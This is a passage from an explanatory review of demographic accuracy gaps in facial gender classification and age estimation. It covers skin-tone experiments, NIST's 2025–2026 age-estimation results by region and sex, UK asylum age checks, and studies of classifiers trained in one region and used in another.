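That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because skin tone looks like a minor but not negligible cause of the gap. Lightening the skin in the photos led the service to label five or nine more of the 212 dark-skinned women correctly, depending on the method. The more realistic method produced the nine, which is only about 4% of the women but about a quarter of the 33 to 37 the service had mislabelled (the paper's figures differ slightly). The photos were well-lit official portraits, so the experiment has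 little bearing on dim selfies.

Hair length was the next possible explanation. Of the dark-skinned women, 72% had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women, and the service did worse on women with short hair in both groups.

| | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% correct | 90% correct |
| Long hair | 92% correct | 99.5% correct |

If the dark-skinned women had the same mix of hair lengths as the light-skinned women, and the accuracy for each length stayed the same, the accuracy gap between the two groups would shrink from about 15 points to about 11.

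The researchers could not convincingly edit hair, so they cropped it out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on celebrity faces with no hair showing. The gap remained in these classifiers. One was right for 66.3% of dark-skinned women and 80.6% of light-skinned women, and another, with a more modern network, was right for about 80% and more than 95%. So a classifier can have this gap even when the pictures show no hair, but hair may still have contributed to the errors of IBM's service, which was given pictures that included it.

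That left the face itself as a possible explanation. Muthukumar and colleagues trained another network on 162,768 celebrity pictures and searched for the smallest part of each image that was enough to get the same answer. For women, this was the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with the lips pink or red. For men, it was the nose and forehead. The researchers suspect that the network learned what heavily made-up celebrities look like. They add that cheekbones and lips differ on average between women of European and of African descent. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they showed only which features are enough for the answer "female" in a network that was not the commercial one, and did not test whether changing those features would correct any of the errors.

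Muthukumar and colleagues' results still help with the original question, because "few dark faces in the training data" can mean that the classifier may have seen few dark pixels, or that it may have seen few women of African descent, with their range of face shapes, hairstyles and make-up. The editing experiment is evidence against the first as the main cause, but the second remains possible. They had hoped to build a classifier that ignores skin tone, so that developers would need less varied data, but ended up asking for training data that vary by ethnicity, profession, culture and income.

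### Whether to measure skin tone at all

Hanaoka and colleagues left the Fitzpatrick scale out of NIST's age tests mainly because a network can use many features besides skin tone, and the editing experiment supports this point. They also distrust Fitzpatrick types read from photographs, because one person's skin colour can vary a lot from picture to picture, and they say the types don't measure pigmentation accurately anyway.

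Buolamwini and Gebru themselves describe the Fitzpatrick scale as coarse. Three of its six types cover people whom others would perceive as White, which leaves three for most of the world. The more recent Monk Skin Tone scale has ten steps. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) argues that the Monk scale follows perceived colour and better represents the range of human skin. It also criticises fairness studies for often replacing skin tone with a crude racial split. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, cites survey evidence that people with darker skin find the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the alternatives.

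A better scale addresses the complaint about pigmentation, but the problem with photographs remains. *Skin Tone in the Wild* describes assigning a Monk tone to an ordinary photograph or video frame as an unsolved problem, and introduces a large labelled dataset for it. The scale is easier to use where people label the faces by hand, as in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025), which checked every measure of picture quality in an international standard for differences by age, gender and Monk tone and found that only certain measures needed attention.

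An audit by skin tone can be useful even if other features of the face cause the errors. In 2017 the three services had overall accuracies between 87.9% and 93.7%, which a company could have presented as evidence that its product was ready for everyone. Breaking the results down by skin tone and sex showed that two of the services each misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. The companies reduced those errors within months, although nobody outside them knew whether the cause was pigment, cheekbones or lipstick. But a skin-tone audit can also lead a developer to the wrong repair. A developer who thought the problem was dark pixels might brighten every picture, and on the evidence above most of the errors would remain.

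### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures are hard to compare with those from 2017 because the tests use different groups and different kinds of images. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tests three widely used gender classifiers, DeepFace, FairFace and InsightFace, on AI-generated faces and reports the results by race. DeepFace and FairFace correctly classified at least 98.5% of men. Accuracy on women depended on how the prompt described them. For Black women described as "unhappy", InsightFace was right 9.5% of the time on images from one version of Stable Diffusion and 1.0% on images from a newer version. For Black women described as "unattractive", the figures were 53.0% and 10.0%. Accuracy also dropped for Asian women, but by less.

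These results are far worse than anything in *Gender Shades*, but the faces are computer-generated. Each image is labelled with the gender in its prompt, so if the generator draws an "unhappy" woman with masculine features, the classifier will look worse than it is. Comparing the classifiers is more informative because all three were tested on the same images. FairFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo trained on their racially balanced dataset, correctly classified between 88.7% and 99.7% of women with negative descriptions. Balanced data may be why it did better, although the three classifiers also differ in other ways.

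For age estimation, the most detailed figures by skin tone come from a vendor. In Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025), the MAE for children aged 6 to 12 rises with skin tone in both sexes:

| Ages 6 to 12 | Tone 1 (lightest) | Tone 2 | Tone 3 (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Boys | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

The error for the darkest-skinned girls is about a third higher than for the lightest-skinned. Two years earlier, Yoti's *Age Estimation White Paper* (2023) used pairs of Fitzpatrick types instead of the three tones. For six-year-old girls, the MAE ranged from 1.2 years for types I and II to 1.9 for types V and VI. The two papers use different ages and skin tone labels, so comparing them doesn't establish how much the gap has narrowed.

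Yoti argues that with suitable thresholds the gap has little practical effect, because the share of children correctly placed under the threshold is very similar for all skin tones. A threshold well above the age limit does have this effect. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports company figures in which the software estimates 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds as under 21, which leaves very little room for groups to differ. A threshold closer to the age limit would give less protection against uneven errors.

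An Australian government trial of age checks led to a sharper disagreement. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025), the Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the trial, judged the country's age estimation firms to be responsive to fairness problems. The trial's final report found "no significant evidence" of systematic differences in error rates between skin tone groups. The Guardian then analysed the trial's data and found that the software was less accurate for people with Indigenous or Southeast Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Young people from these groups were more likely to pass as over the age limit, and older people were more likely to fail.

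Both findings could be right, since a test by skin tone can miss errors specific to Southeast Asian faces. Regulators who accept good results on that test as evidence of fairness would also miss such errors.

In a 2026 study cited by POST, the UK Parliament's research office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified the shortage of high-quality, representative data as the main barrier to better accuracy and fairness in facial age estimation. The department also doubts that the market will fix the shortage by itself.

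## Age estimation error by region of birth

An audit by skin tone can miss errors that fall mainly on people from one part of the world, as the dispute over the Australian trial suggests. NIST's evaluation of age estimators instead compares errors by region of birth. Hanaoka and colleagues published the first report, covering six algorithms, in May 2024, and the August 2025 edition covers 33. NIST says developers anywhere can take part for free and submit a new version at most once every four months.

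### The photographs and the six regions

The evaluation uses four large sets of photographs, each for a different purpose.

| Set | Images | People | Source | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | 5.7 million | US consulates in Mexico | Comparison with 2014 |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | US arrests | Accuracy on standard photographs |
| Application | 1.1 million | 0.8 million | US immigration offices | Age checks and demographic groups |
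| Border | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | Webcams at US entry points | Effect of poor image quality |

The regional figures below come from the application photographs, which show people born in more than 100 countries. NIST uses only 34 of those countries, in six regions.

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| East Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan, Tanzania |
| West Africa | Benin, Ghana, Liberia, Mali, Nigeria, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo |
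| East Europe | Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Russia, Ukraine |
| East Asia | China, Japan, Korea, Taiwan |
| South Asia | Afghanistan, Bangladesh, India, Myanmar, Nepal, Pakistan |
| South-East Asia | Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam |

NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because it has no better data. The arrest photographs come with race labels, but Hanaoka and colleagues consider them unreliable, and they rejected skin type for the reasons given earlier. Birthplace is in the immigration records, and it is relevant in practice because most users of a service launched in Vietnam will have been born there. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on one algorithm, describes region of birth as often a strong indicator of ethnicity. Country of birth is a stronger indicator for Vietnam, where the Kinh make up 85% of the population, than for Nigeria,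 which has no majority ethnic group.

Hanaoka and colleagues write that a country-level analysis would be warranted if accuracy turned out to depend on region. It does, but the August 2025 tables still group people by region, not country, so Afghan and Indian teenagers are in the same column. The tables have no column for Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa or southern Africa.

Most comparisons below cover only 17-year-olds, so differences in age mix do not distort them. The groups are fairly small, from 316 West African men to 1,563 East Asian men. NIST estimates uncertainty by resampling each group 1,000 times, which works badly when nobody in a group passes. The estimate is then 0% plus or minus 0, although with 316 people the true rate could be almost 1%.

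### Men aged 17

The table shows the share of 17-year-old men that each of four algorithms estimated to be 25 or older. NIST names each algorithm after its developer and adds a number that increases with each new version.

| Region of birth | neurotechnology-000 | neurotechnology-001 | idemia-002 | hzailu-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 76% | 12% | 0% | 55% |
| West Africa | 84% | 10% | 3% | 67% |
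| East Europe | 6% | 6% | 0% | 44% |
| East Asia | 36% | 37% | 0.4% | 34% |
| South Asia | 20% | 20% | 0.6% | 68% |
| South-East Asia | 28% | 26% | 0.6% | 53% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The first age estimation algorithm from Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian company, let through 6% of East European men but 84% of West African men, for whom it provided almost no age check. A successor submitted nine months later reduced the West African rate to 10%. Rates for regions outside Africa barely changed. East Asian men then had the highest rate, 37%, only because the African rates had fallen below it.

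Such gaps are not inevitable. The French company Idemia's idemia-002 accepted at most 3% of men from any region. The highest rate was among West African men, about ten of 316.

The Gini coefficient would rank these algorithms very differently. NIST computes it as:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ)

Here xᵢ is the false positive rate in group i, M is the number of groups and μ is their average rate. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two groups divided by twice the average rate. For neurotechnology-000, the average gap between two regions is about 38 percentage points. For idemia-002 it is about one point, but the average rate is so low that the Gini coefficient is higher, at 0.75 against 0.45. The Chinese algorithm hzailu-001 has one of the lowest coefficients in the evaluation because it fails in every region, accepting between a third and two thirds of the men. A regulator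 who set only a maximum Gini coefficient would approve hzailu-001 and reject idemia-002.

### Women, and exceptions to the usual order

Among people aged 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls than for boys. For example, Yoti's yoti-003 accepted 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls. Even idemia-002 accepted 7% of 17-year-old West African women, so its maximum false positive rate of 3% holds only for men.

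Hanaoka and colleagues do not explain the difference between the sexes. Make-up is an obvious possible cause, and they list cosmetics among the things an age estimator should tolerate, but they did not measure its effect in their evaluation.

| Region of birth, women aged 17 | dermalog-001 | hzailu-001 | innovatrics-001 | idemia-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 13% | 39% | 17% | 3% |
| West Africa | 7% | 61% | 22% | 7% |
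| East Europe | 31% | 66% | 2% | 3% |
| East Asia | 14% | 40% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| South Asia | 24% | 51% | 4% | 1.8% |
| South-East Asia | 20% | 48% | 1% | 2% |

For most algorithms the African rates are the highest, but dermalog-001, from a German company, reverses this order for women. It accepted 31% of East European women and 7% of West African women, compared with 4% of East European men and 9% of West African men. A developer who compared regions without separating the sexes would see a much smaller gap than the one for women, because the regional differences for men and women partly cancel.

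The other notable exception is hzailu-001, from Hangzhuo AIlu Network Information Technology. Its lowest rate for men was 34%, for East Asians, compared with 68% for South Asians. This looks like an advantage for faces from the developer's own region, and NIST's study of face recognition found something similar for algorithms from China. However, the advantage does not appear among women, where East Africans had about the same rate as East Asians. It is also missing from the first algorithm by Cyberlink, a developer in Taiwan, which accepted 9% of East Asian men and 4% of East European men.

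### Why average error hides the gaps

The Slovak algorithm innovatrics-001 has an MAE of 2.3 years for people aged 18 to 24 on the application photographs, the second lowest of the 33 algorithms. Its false positive rate for 17-year-old West African women is 22%, about sixteen times its rate for East Asian women. The idemia-002 algorithm has a slightly higher MAE of 2.6 years but wrongly accepted a third as many of the West African women. A company choosing between the two by MAE would therefore pick the one that wrongly accepts more of them.

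The overall mean absolute error (MAE) can hide a large regional difference in how many 17-year-olds pass a Challenge-25 check. A 17-year-old passes only if the estimate is about eight years or more too high, and a few such errors barely change the MAE. Suppose the errors for 17-year-olds in region A are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.5 years. The MAE is then 2.8 years, and 1.1% of them pass. If estimates in region B have the same spread but run three years too high on average, the MAE is about a third larger, at 3.8 years, while the share who pass is about seven times as large, at 7.7%. If region B supplies 5% of the test photographs and region A the rest, the overall MAE rises only from 2.79 to 2.84 years, which is too little to reveal the problem.

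Neurotechnology's two algorithms are a real example of this. The false positive rate for 17-year-old West African women fell from 64% to 9% between the two versions, but the MAE for all women aged 18 to 30 in the application photographs stayed at 3.8 years. On the Mexican visa photographs, which cover all ages, the MAE rose slightly, from 4.54 to 4.65 years.

MAE is more relevant when measured on teenagers, but an algorithm with a lower MAE can still wrongly accept more of them. For girls aged 14 to 17, yoti-003 had an MAE of 3.1 years and cyberlink-001 had 3.7, yet yoti-003 accepted 5.6% of those girls and cyberlink-001 accepted 2.3%. A regional audit therefore needs the false positive rate for each combination of sex and region, at the challenge age that the service will use.

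### The 2026 results

The gaps in the 2025 tables are partly out of date. NIST last updated its results on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo, and several developers had submitted new versions by then.

Dermalog improved the most. Its fourth entry, numbered 003, had the lowest Challenge-25 false positive rate of any algorithm in May 2026, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. This headline rate appears to be the average for 17-year-olds over 12 groups (two sexes in each of six regions), because the 2024 headline rates in Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* match that average in NIST's tables. The company's previous version had a rate of 15.2% on the same measure in August 2025, the seventh highest of the 33 algorithms.

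The low average also limits how unequal the new version can be. If all its errors fell on one of the 12 groups, that group's rate would be 12 × 1.7%, or about 20%. The previous version accepted 31% of East European women, so the largest gap between groups must have shrunk unless the true average is well above the estimated 1.7%. One group could still have a rate several times the average.

Other developers also improved on African faces. Innovatrics reduced its MAE for East African men and women to below 3.5 years in the May update, and the German company Cognitec reduced its error for East African women. In February, the American company ROC had the lowest MAE for West Africans of both sexes and for South Asian women, but ranked 12th and 13th for East Asians (Biometric Update, *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*). These gains are in MAE, so they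 are weaker evidence than Dermalog's about how well age checks work.

As with the early versions, no algorithm is best overall. NIST noted in its first results that an algorithm that does well on some groups can do poorly on others. Singal (September 2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, found that rankings still shift with demographics, image resolution, thresholds and the weight given to each age. A service that launches in a new country can't rely on a supplier's overall ranking, and a regional error figure from two versions ago may be much too high or too low.

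### What may cause the gaps

Hanaoka and colleagues expected the gaps to differ between algorithms because AI models tend to do worse on groups that are scarce in the training data, and developers usually train on image collections they own or curate. Much of the evidence fits. For 17-year-old men, East Europeans had the lowest false positive rate, or tied for it, with 27 of the 33 algorithms, and West Africans had the highest with 23.

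But developers do not disclose their training data to NIST, and several other causes could produce the same pattern. Many births in parts of Africa and South Asia go unregistered, so some recorded ages may be wrong. Cameras may expose dark skin badly even in an immigration office. Faces may also age differently across regions, which would be concept shift.

Every algorithm received the same photographs with the same recorded ages, and idemia-002 accepted only about ten of the 316 West African men. Wrong birth dates and poor exposure can therefore explain at most a small part of neurotechnology-000's 84%. They could explain much of the difference between 0% and 3% in the best algorithms, since a few mislabelled people would be enough to produce it.

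Neurotechnology's second version is the most suggestive case, because the rates for African faces fell sharply while the others stayed about the same. The company may have added African faces to its training data, but the same pattern would appear if it had only corrected an offset for faces the network identifies as African, like the separate cut-off for region B in the two-region example. NIST tests the finished software and has no record of what changed.

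We can't infer where the training faces came from based on the developer's location either. Viante.AI, in the United Arab Emirates, accepted 2% of East European men and at least 25% of the men from every other region. That would be strange if it had trained mainly on faces from the Gulf, so it may have used mostly European faces. This is a guess that the evaluation can't test. Testing it would take an experiment that changes only the regional mix of the training faces.

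The regional figures also describe migrants to the United States. These migrants may differ in wealth, health and outdoor work from people who stay in their home region, and each of these could affect how old they look.

### Asylum seekers in the UK

The British government plans to use facial age estimation to help settle disputes over whether an asylum seeker is a child. In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that it was likely to be the most cost-effective way to do so. The Home Office aimed to build it into its age assessments during 2026, subject to testing.

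The Refugee Council raised concerns about the software's accuracy and ethics, and Human Rights Watch argued that it cannot allow for children whose faces show the effects of trauma, malnutrition or a dangerous sea crossing. The government responds that the software would give officials a quick check on their own judgement when they doubt someone's age, and that it is much cheaper than X-rays or MRI scans and needs no medical procedure.

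The NIST results support some of the charities' concern, though how much depends on the algorithm. A false positive here means that officials may treat a child as an adult and house the child among adults. With a challenge age of 25, the false positive rate across the 33 algorithms ranged from 0.6% to 68% for 17-year-old South Asian males and from 0% to 76% for East African males of the same age. The best algorithms would rarely mistake a 17-year-old for someone of 25 or older, at least in a good photograph.

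Conditions in asylum cases are rarely so favourable. Most disputes presumably involve people who look about 18, and a buffer of seven years would leave nearly all of them undecided. A smaller buffer settles more cases but leads to more misjudged children. Hanaoka and colleagues designed a weighted false positive rate for age checks on restricted goods. For idemia-002, lowering the challenge age from 25 to 22 raised this rate from 0.3% to 1.5%. Photographs taken at a port may also resemble NIST's border webcam images more than its office portraits. With yoti-003, the false positive rate for boys aged 14 to 17 was 0.8% on the portraits and 7.7% on the webcam images. With idemia-002, the increase was smaller, from 0.2% to 0.5%.

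The software can also consistently misjudge an individual from a region where its error rate is low. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 daily self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than two decades. All six algorithms in the first report overestimated his age by around five years in almost every picture. An official who took a second photograph of someone like this would get the same error again and might take it as confirmation of the first estimate.

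Many people seek asylum in Britain from Eritrea, Iran, Iraq and Syria, none of which is in NIST's six regions.

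## What happens when the training region changes

NIST tests finished software without knowing what its developers trained it on, so its tests can't isolate the effect of changing the training region. Researchers can measure that effect only if they train classifiers themselves, or at least know where the labelled examples came from, and they have rarely done this for age checks. Most of the evidence comes from studies of chest X-rays, phone records and face recognition, which don't all apply equally well to selfies.

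### US chest X-ray classifiers in six other countries

Neural networks can predict age, race and sex from a chest X-ray, which worries developers of diagnostic software because a diagnosis could then depend partly on race. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Bachina, Garin and colleagues tested whether such classifiers still work outside the country their training data came from. They trained separate networks for sex, age and race on X-rays from hospitals in California, Massachusetts and Maryland, then tested them on other US images and on seven datasets from Brazil, China, India, Japan, Spain and Vietnam.

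The measure was AUROC, which for sex is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On US images, the sex classifiers scored above 0.98 and the age classifiers above 0.80, even when the images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data. On most of the foreign image sets, the sex classifiers scored above 0.90 and the age classifiers above 0.80.

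Bachina and colleagues conclude that both generalised well, but accuracy for sex could still have fallen substantially. If the scores of each sex follow a bell curve, the best cut-off misclassifies about 7% of patients at an AUROC of 0.98 and about 18% at 0.90.

The AUROC also doesn't reflect an offset between regions, because it depends only on how the scores rank within each region. In the two-region example, it is 0.92 in both, although the same cut-off lets through nearly twice as many minors in B as in A. A foreign hospital that kept the American cut-off could therefore get more errors than the AUROC suggests. The age result has little bearing on age checks, because the age bands were 20 years wide and the youngest covered ages 0 to 20.

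The race classifiers scored above 0.82 on US images but did not transfer to other countries. The foreign patients had no race labels, so the researchers compared the predictions with each country's census. In China, India, Japan and Vietnam, more than 99% of people fit the US category "Asian", so almost any other prediction is wrong, yet the predictions were far from these figures. The check is weaker for Brazil and Spain, where 43.5% and 79% of people fit the US category "White", because a hospital's patients may not resemble the whole country.

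Part of this failure could be label shift. Suppose 5% of the training patients were Asian, and the features of one Indian patient's X-ray are ten times as common among Asian patients as among others. A classifier that has learned the American proportions would give this patient a 34% probability of being Asian. With Indian proportions, the same evidence gives about 99.9%. If label shift is the main cause, adjusting the classifier to the local proportions would correct most of the errors. But Bachina and colleagues suspect that the networks' ability to predict race may not hold outside a specific cultural context, and adjusting the proportions would not fix that.

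### Phone records

Many phone companies in poorer countries don't know their customers' sex, because people buy prepaid SIM cards without giving any details. In *Improving official statistics in emerging markets using machine learning*, Jahani, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017) predicted customers' sex from records of who called or texted whom, when and from where. They computed over 1,400 measures, such as average call length, for each of more than half a million people in two unnamed countries, one in Europe and one in South Asia.

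The study used the same method in both countries but trained a new classifier in each, on 10,000 people from that country whose sex was known. Accuracy across all users was 74.3% in the European country and 74.5% in the South Asian one.

The two classifiers relied on different behaviour. In the European country, the most informative measure was the longest delay in answering a text on weekdays, typically about 25 minutes for women and 18 for men. In the South Asian country, it was the share of weekend night calls that the person had started, typically 22% for women and 48% for men. The five best measures in the European country mostly concerned texting, while those in the South Asian country concerned calls and movement.

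Some of these patterns can reverse. Jahani and colleagues cite earlier research from Rwanda, where women start more calls than men at night, possibly because calls are cheaper then. A classifier trained in the South Asian country would tend to misclassify those women as men. This is concept shift, so more South Asian data would not help. Jahani and colleagues conclude that a phone-record classifier needs training data from the country and period in which it is used, since a change in call prices can change behaviour. They expect image classifiers to be less sensitive to country and period.

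Training doesn't need very many local labels. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 5,000 training examples, and in the European country, increasing the number from 15,000 to 500,000 raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

Jahani and colleagues also estimated the share of women in a group, such as people displaced by a flood. Simply counting the people labelled female gives a biased answer, so they corrected it using the classifier's known error rates:

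true share of women = (share labelled female − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this formula, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of women labelled female, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of men labelled female. With the best method, the corrected shares were off by just over one percentage point on average in both countries. But the error rates also have to be local. In the South Asian country, one of the classifiers had a TPR of 67.2% and an FPR of 23.6%, so it would label 45.4% of a half-female group as female. Correcting that figure with the local rates gives 50%, while using the European rates of 74.5% and 25.6% gives about 40%.

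*Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (2023) tests how well trained models work in other countries. The models predicted a user's social situation, which is not a demographic attribute, from phone data. For each of five countries, the researchers compared a model trained on the other four with one trained locally. The imported model always had the lower AUROC, by 3% in the country with the least data and by 12.7% in Mongolia, which had a lot. The 3% gap may be small because a local model trained on little data is easier to match. Models trained in Denmark and the UK did not transfer especially well even to other European countries.

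### Names

Separate name lists for each country would stop a name classifier from labelling Italian men named Andrea as female. Chinese names in Latin letters are harder to classify. "Wei" can stand for several characters, some typical of men's names and others of women's, and the Latin spelling doesn't show which. More labelled examples of "Wei" would give a better estimate of the odds that someone with that name is a man, but they couldn't recover the character.

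### Estimating age in Senegal

In the Senegalese test, Helleringer, You and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate age from a photograph instead of relying on the age recorded in a survey (*Improving age measurement in low- and middle-income countries through computer vision*). Fertility surveys usually include women aged 15 to 49, but many people in low-income countries don't know their exact age. Interviewers then guess it from the number of children or the years since marriage, and some interviewers misstate ages on purpose to avoid long sections of the questionnaire.

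They needed to photograph people whose ages were reliably known, so they chose Niakhar, a rural area where researchers have recorded births and deaths almost continuously since 1962. They selected 515 women, and 353 took part. Two fieldworkers photographed the participants in front of a grey cloth, using phones that cost about $100 each.

A few hundred faces are far too few to train a large neural network, so Helleringer and colleagues used an existing one, trained on nearly a million pictures to recognise people, without changing it. The network converted each portrait into 4,096 numbers, and a simple linear model learned to predict age from those numbers. To test this method, the researchers left out one woman at a time, trained the linear model on the rest and estimated the age of the woman left out.

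The MAE was 4.62 years for the 284 women whose exact ages the researchers knew, all between 18 and 53. If those ages were evenly spread, guessing the middle of the range for everyone would give an MAE of 8.75 years. A quarter of the errors were seven years or more, so the model is no use for an age check. It separated women over 50 from younger ones well, with an AUROC above 0.95. The MAE probably slightly understates the model's error, because the researchers chose the settings that were most accurate on the same women.

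Helleringer and colleagues point out that systems trained on FG-NET, a set of about 1,000 photographs of 82 people, have errors of four to five years. A small local set therefore worked about as well in Senegal as a small set does elsewhere. They report that models trained on European and East Asian faces did poorly in earlier attempts to estimate the ages of people of African descent. They did not run such a model on the Niakhar portraits, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the local labels reduced the error. They also doubt that African American faces could replace local ones in training, since nutrition and smoking differ between the two populations and may change how a face ages.

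### Testing face classifiers on other collections

FairFace, the dataset that Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced by race, should be a better starting point for transfer than a dataset of celebrities. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of image generators, includes a test of the FairFace classifier on real portraits from other collections. On the Chicago Face Database, the classifier was right about sex 97% of the time and about race, in four groups, roughly 90% of the time. It put about 86% of the people in FACES, a German dataset without children, in the correct age group. Most age mistakes were between neighbouring groups, such as 20–39 and 40–59. These results are solid, but they come from the United States and Germany, where training faces are not scarce.

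*Apparent Age Estimation* (Go, Marqueses and colleagues, 2026) included a small test in the Philippines. Apparent age is the age other people think someone is, and researchers measure it by asking many volunteers to guess. The team at De La Salle University in Manila trained models on IMDB-WIKI, the set of celebrity photographs, and then on smaller sets with volunteers' guesses. One of these, APPA-REAL, also has the true ages.

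On 40 photographs of Filipino celebrities that the researchers labelled themselves, their most accurate model had an MAE of 7.05 years. On APPA-REAL, its average error across six groups by race and sex was 3.59 years against the guessed ages and 5.68 against the true ones. The error on the Filipino photographs was therefore about double or about a quarter higher, depending on which comparison is fairer. A model trained further on FairFace had a slightly lower MAE on these photographs, 6.82 years, but 40 photographs are too few for a difference of 0.23 years to mean much.

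Accuracy can also differ between two collections because of how the pictures were prepared. *Unraveling the Age Estimation Puzzle* (2023), a comparison of age estimation methods, attributes more of the variation in accuracy to face alignment, how much of the face is in the frame and the size of the pretraining set than to the choice of method. If Filipino photographs were cropped more tightly than the training images, the resulting error would look like a regional gap.

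The APPA-REAL results also suggest a problem with the labels. For African American men, the best model's estimates differed from the volunteers' guesses by an average of 2.92 years, one of the smallest errors of any group. They differed from the men's true ages by 6.45 years, the largest error of any group. For White men, the two errors were 3.53 and 5.00 years. The model had apparently learned to agree with the volunteers, who were poor judges of Black men's ages.

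### Changing the mix of races in age estimation

The obvious response to an uneven training set is to even it out. Panić, Marjanović and Bezdan (2024), in *Addressing Demographic Bias in Age Estimation Models through Optimized Dataset Composition*, tried two ways of doing this with existing networks that they retrained to estimate age. They used two public sets:

| Set | Total | White | Black | Asian |
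|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 23,705 | 10,078 | 4,526 | 3,434 |
| APPA-REAL | 7,691 | 6,686 | 231 | 674 |

Oversampling, which repeats pictures from the smaller groups until the groups are the same size, did not equalise the errors. This is consistent with the law that Rolf and colleagues fitted, in which a group's error depends on how many of its own examples the model has. To match the number of White faces in APPA-REAL, each Black face would have to appear about 29 times, but the model would still have seen only 231 different Black faces. In *The Impact of Demographic Composition in UTKFace and APPA-REAL Datasets on Fairness*, a 2025 reanalysis of the earlier results, Panić argues that full equalisation by oversampling can even widen the gaps, because the model overfits the repeated pictures.

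Removing pictures from the largest group worked better. The MAE then varied less between ethnic groups, and Panić recommends doing this in moderation. Making the groups in APPA-REAL equal in size would mean discarding over 90% of the pictures. The MAE can also vary less because the estimates for White faces get worse, without any improvement for the people who had the worst estimates.

Go and colleagues' results show how this happens. They trained 18 models, one for each combination of six dataset sequences and three training objectives, and compared models with and without the extra round on FairFace. The table gives the most accurate objective's average error in years, measured against the guessed ages.

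| Group | Without FairFace | With FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| African American women | 2.93 | 4.60 |
| African American men | 2.92 | 3.85 |
| Asian women | 4.33 | 4.62 |
| Asian men | 3.77 | 3.40 |
| White women | 4.08 | 4.26 |
| White men | 3.53 | 3.82 |

The standard deviation between the groups fell from 0.58 to 0.49 years, which Go and colleagues take as progress towards equity. But errors rose for every group except Asian men, and they rose most for the two groups whose errors had been lowest. With a second objective, the FairFace round reduced the standard deviation from 0.68 to 0.50 with almost no increase in average error. With the third, it reduced the average error but increased the standard deviation. The differences are small and the test set contains few Black faces, so I would not draw strong conclusions from any one of these figures.

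### NIST's face recognition study

Face recognition gives stronger evidence about training regions, but it matches identities rather than classifying people by demographic group. A recogniser converts two pictures into lists of numbers, measures how similar the lists are and reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, object that people often cite audits of gender classifiers as evidence against face recognition. Using face recognition results as evidence about demographic classifiers requires just as much caution.

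Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. With good-quality photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. These rates could differ between countries by a factor of 100. False negative rates, which measure how often an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than three.

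Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, so the usual gap between East Asian and White faces was absent or reversed. Grother (2022), in *Summarizing Demographic Differentials*, adds that some Chinese algorithms have higher false match rates for Europeans.

This comparison is a natural experiment. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers trained on more Chinese faces, but Grother and colleagues knew only where the developers were based, not what data they used. A Chinese company may also have chosen its network design and settings by testing them on Chinese faces, which could have a similar effect even if the training data were the same.

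The gaps also depend heavily on the developer. In searches of a large database, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) notes that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate.

### Why equal shares did not give equal accuracy

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained their own recognisers for *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, so the training data was known. They used a public dataset that divides people into four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. In the first experiment, they trained on one group at a time and tested on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the strongest of their four types of recogniser classified correctly. Guessing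 would score 50%.

| Trained on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

For African and Caucasian faces, accuracy was highest when the recogniser had trained on the same group, but this was not true for Asian and Indian faces. For all four types of recogniser, training only on African or only on Caucasian faces gave higher accuracy on Indian faces than training on Indian faces did.

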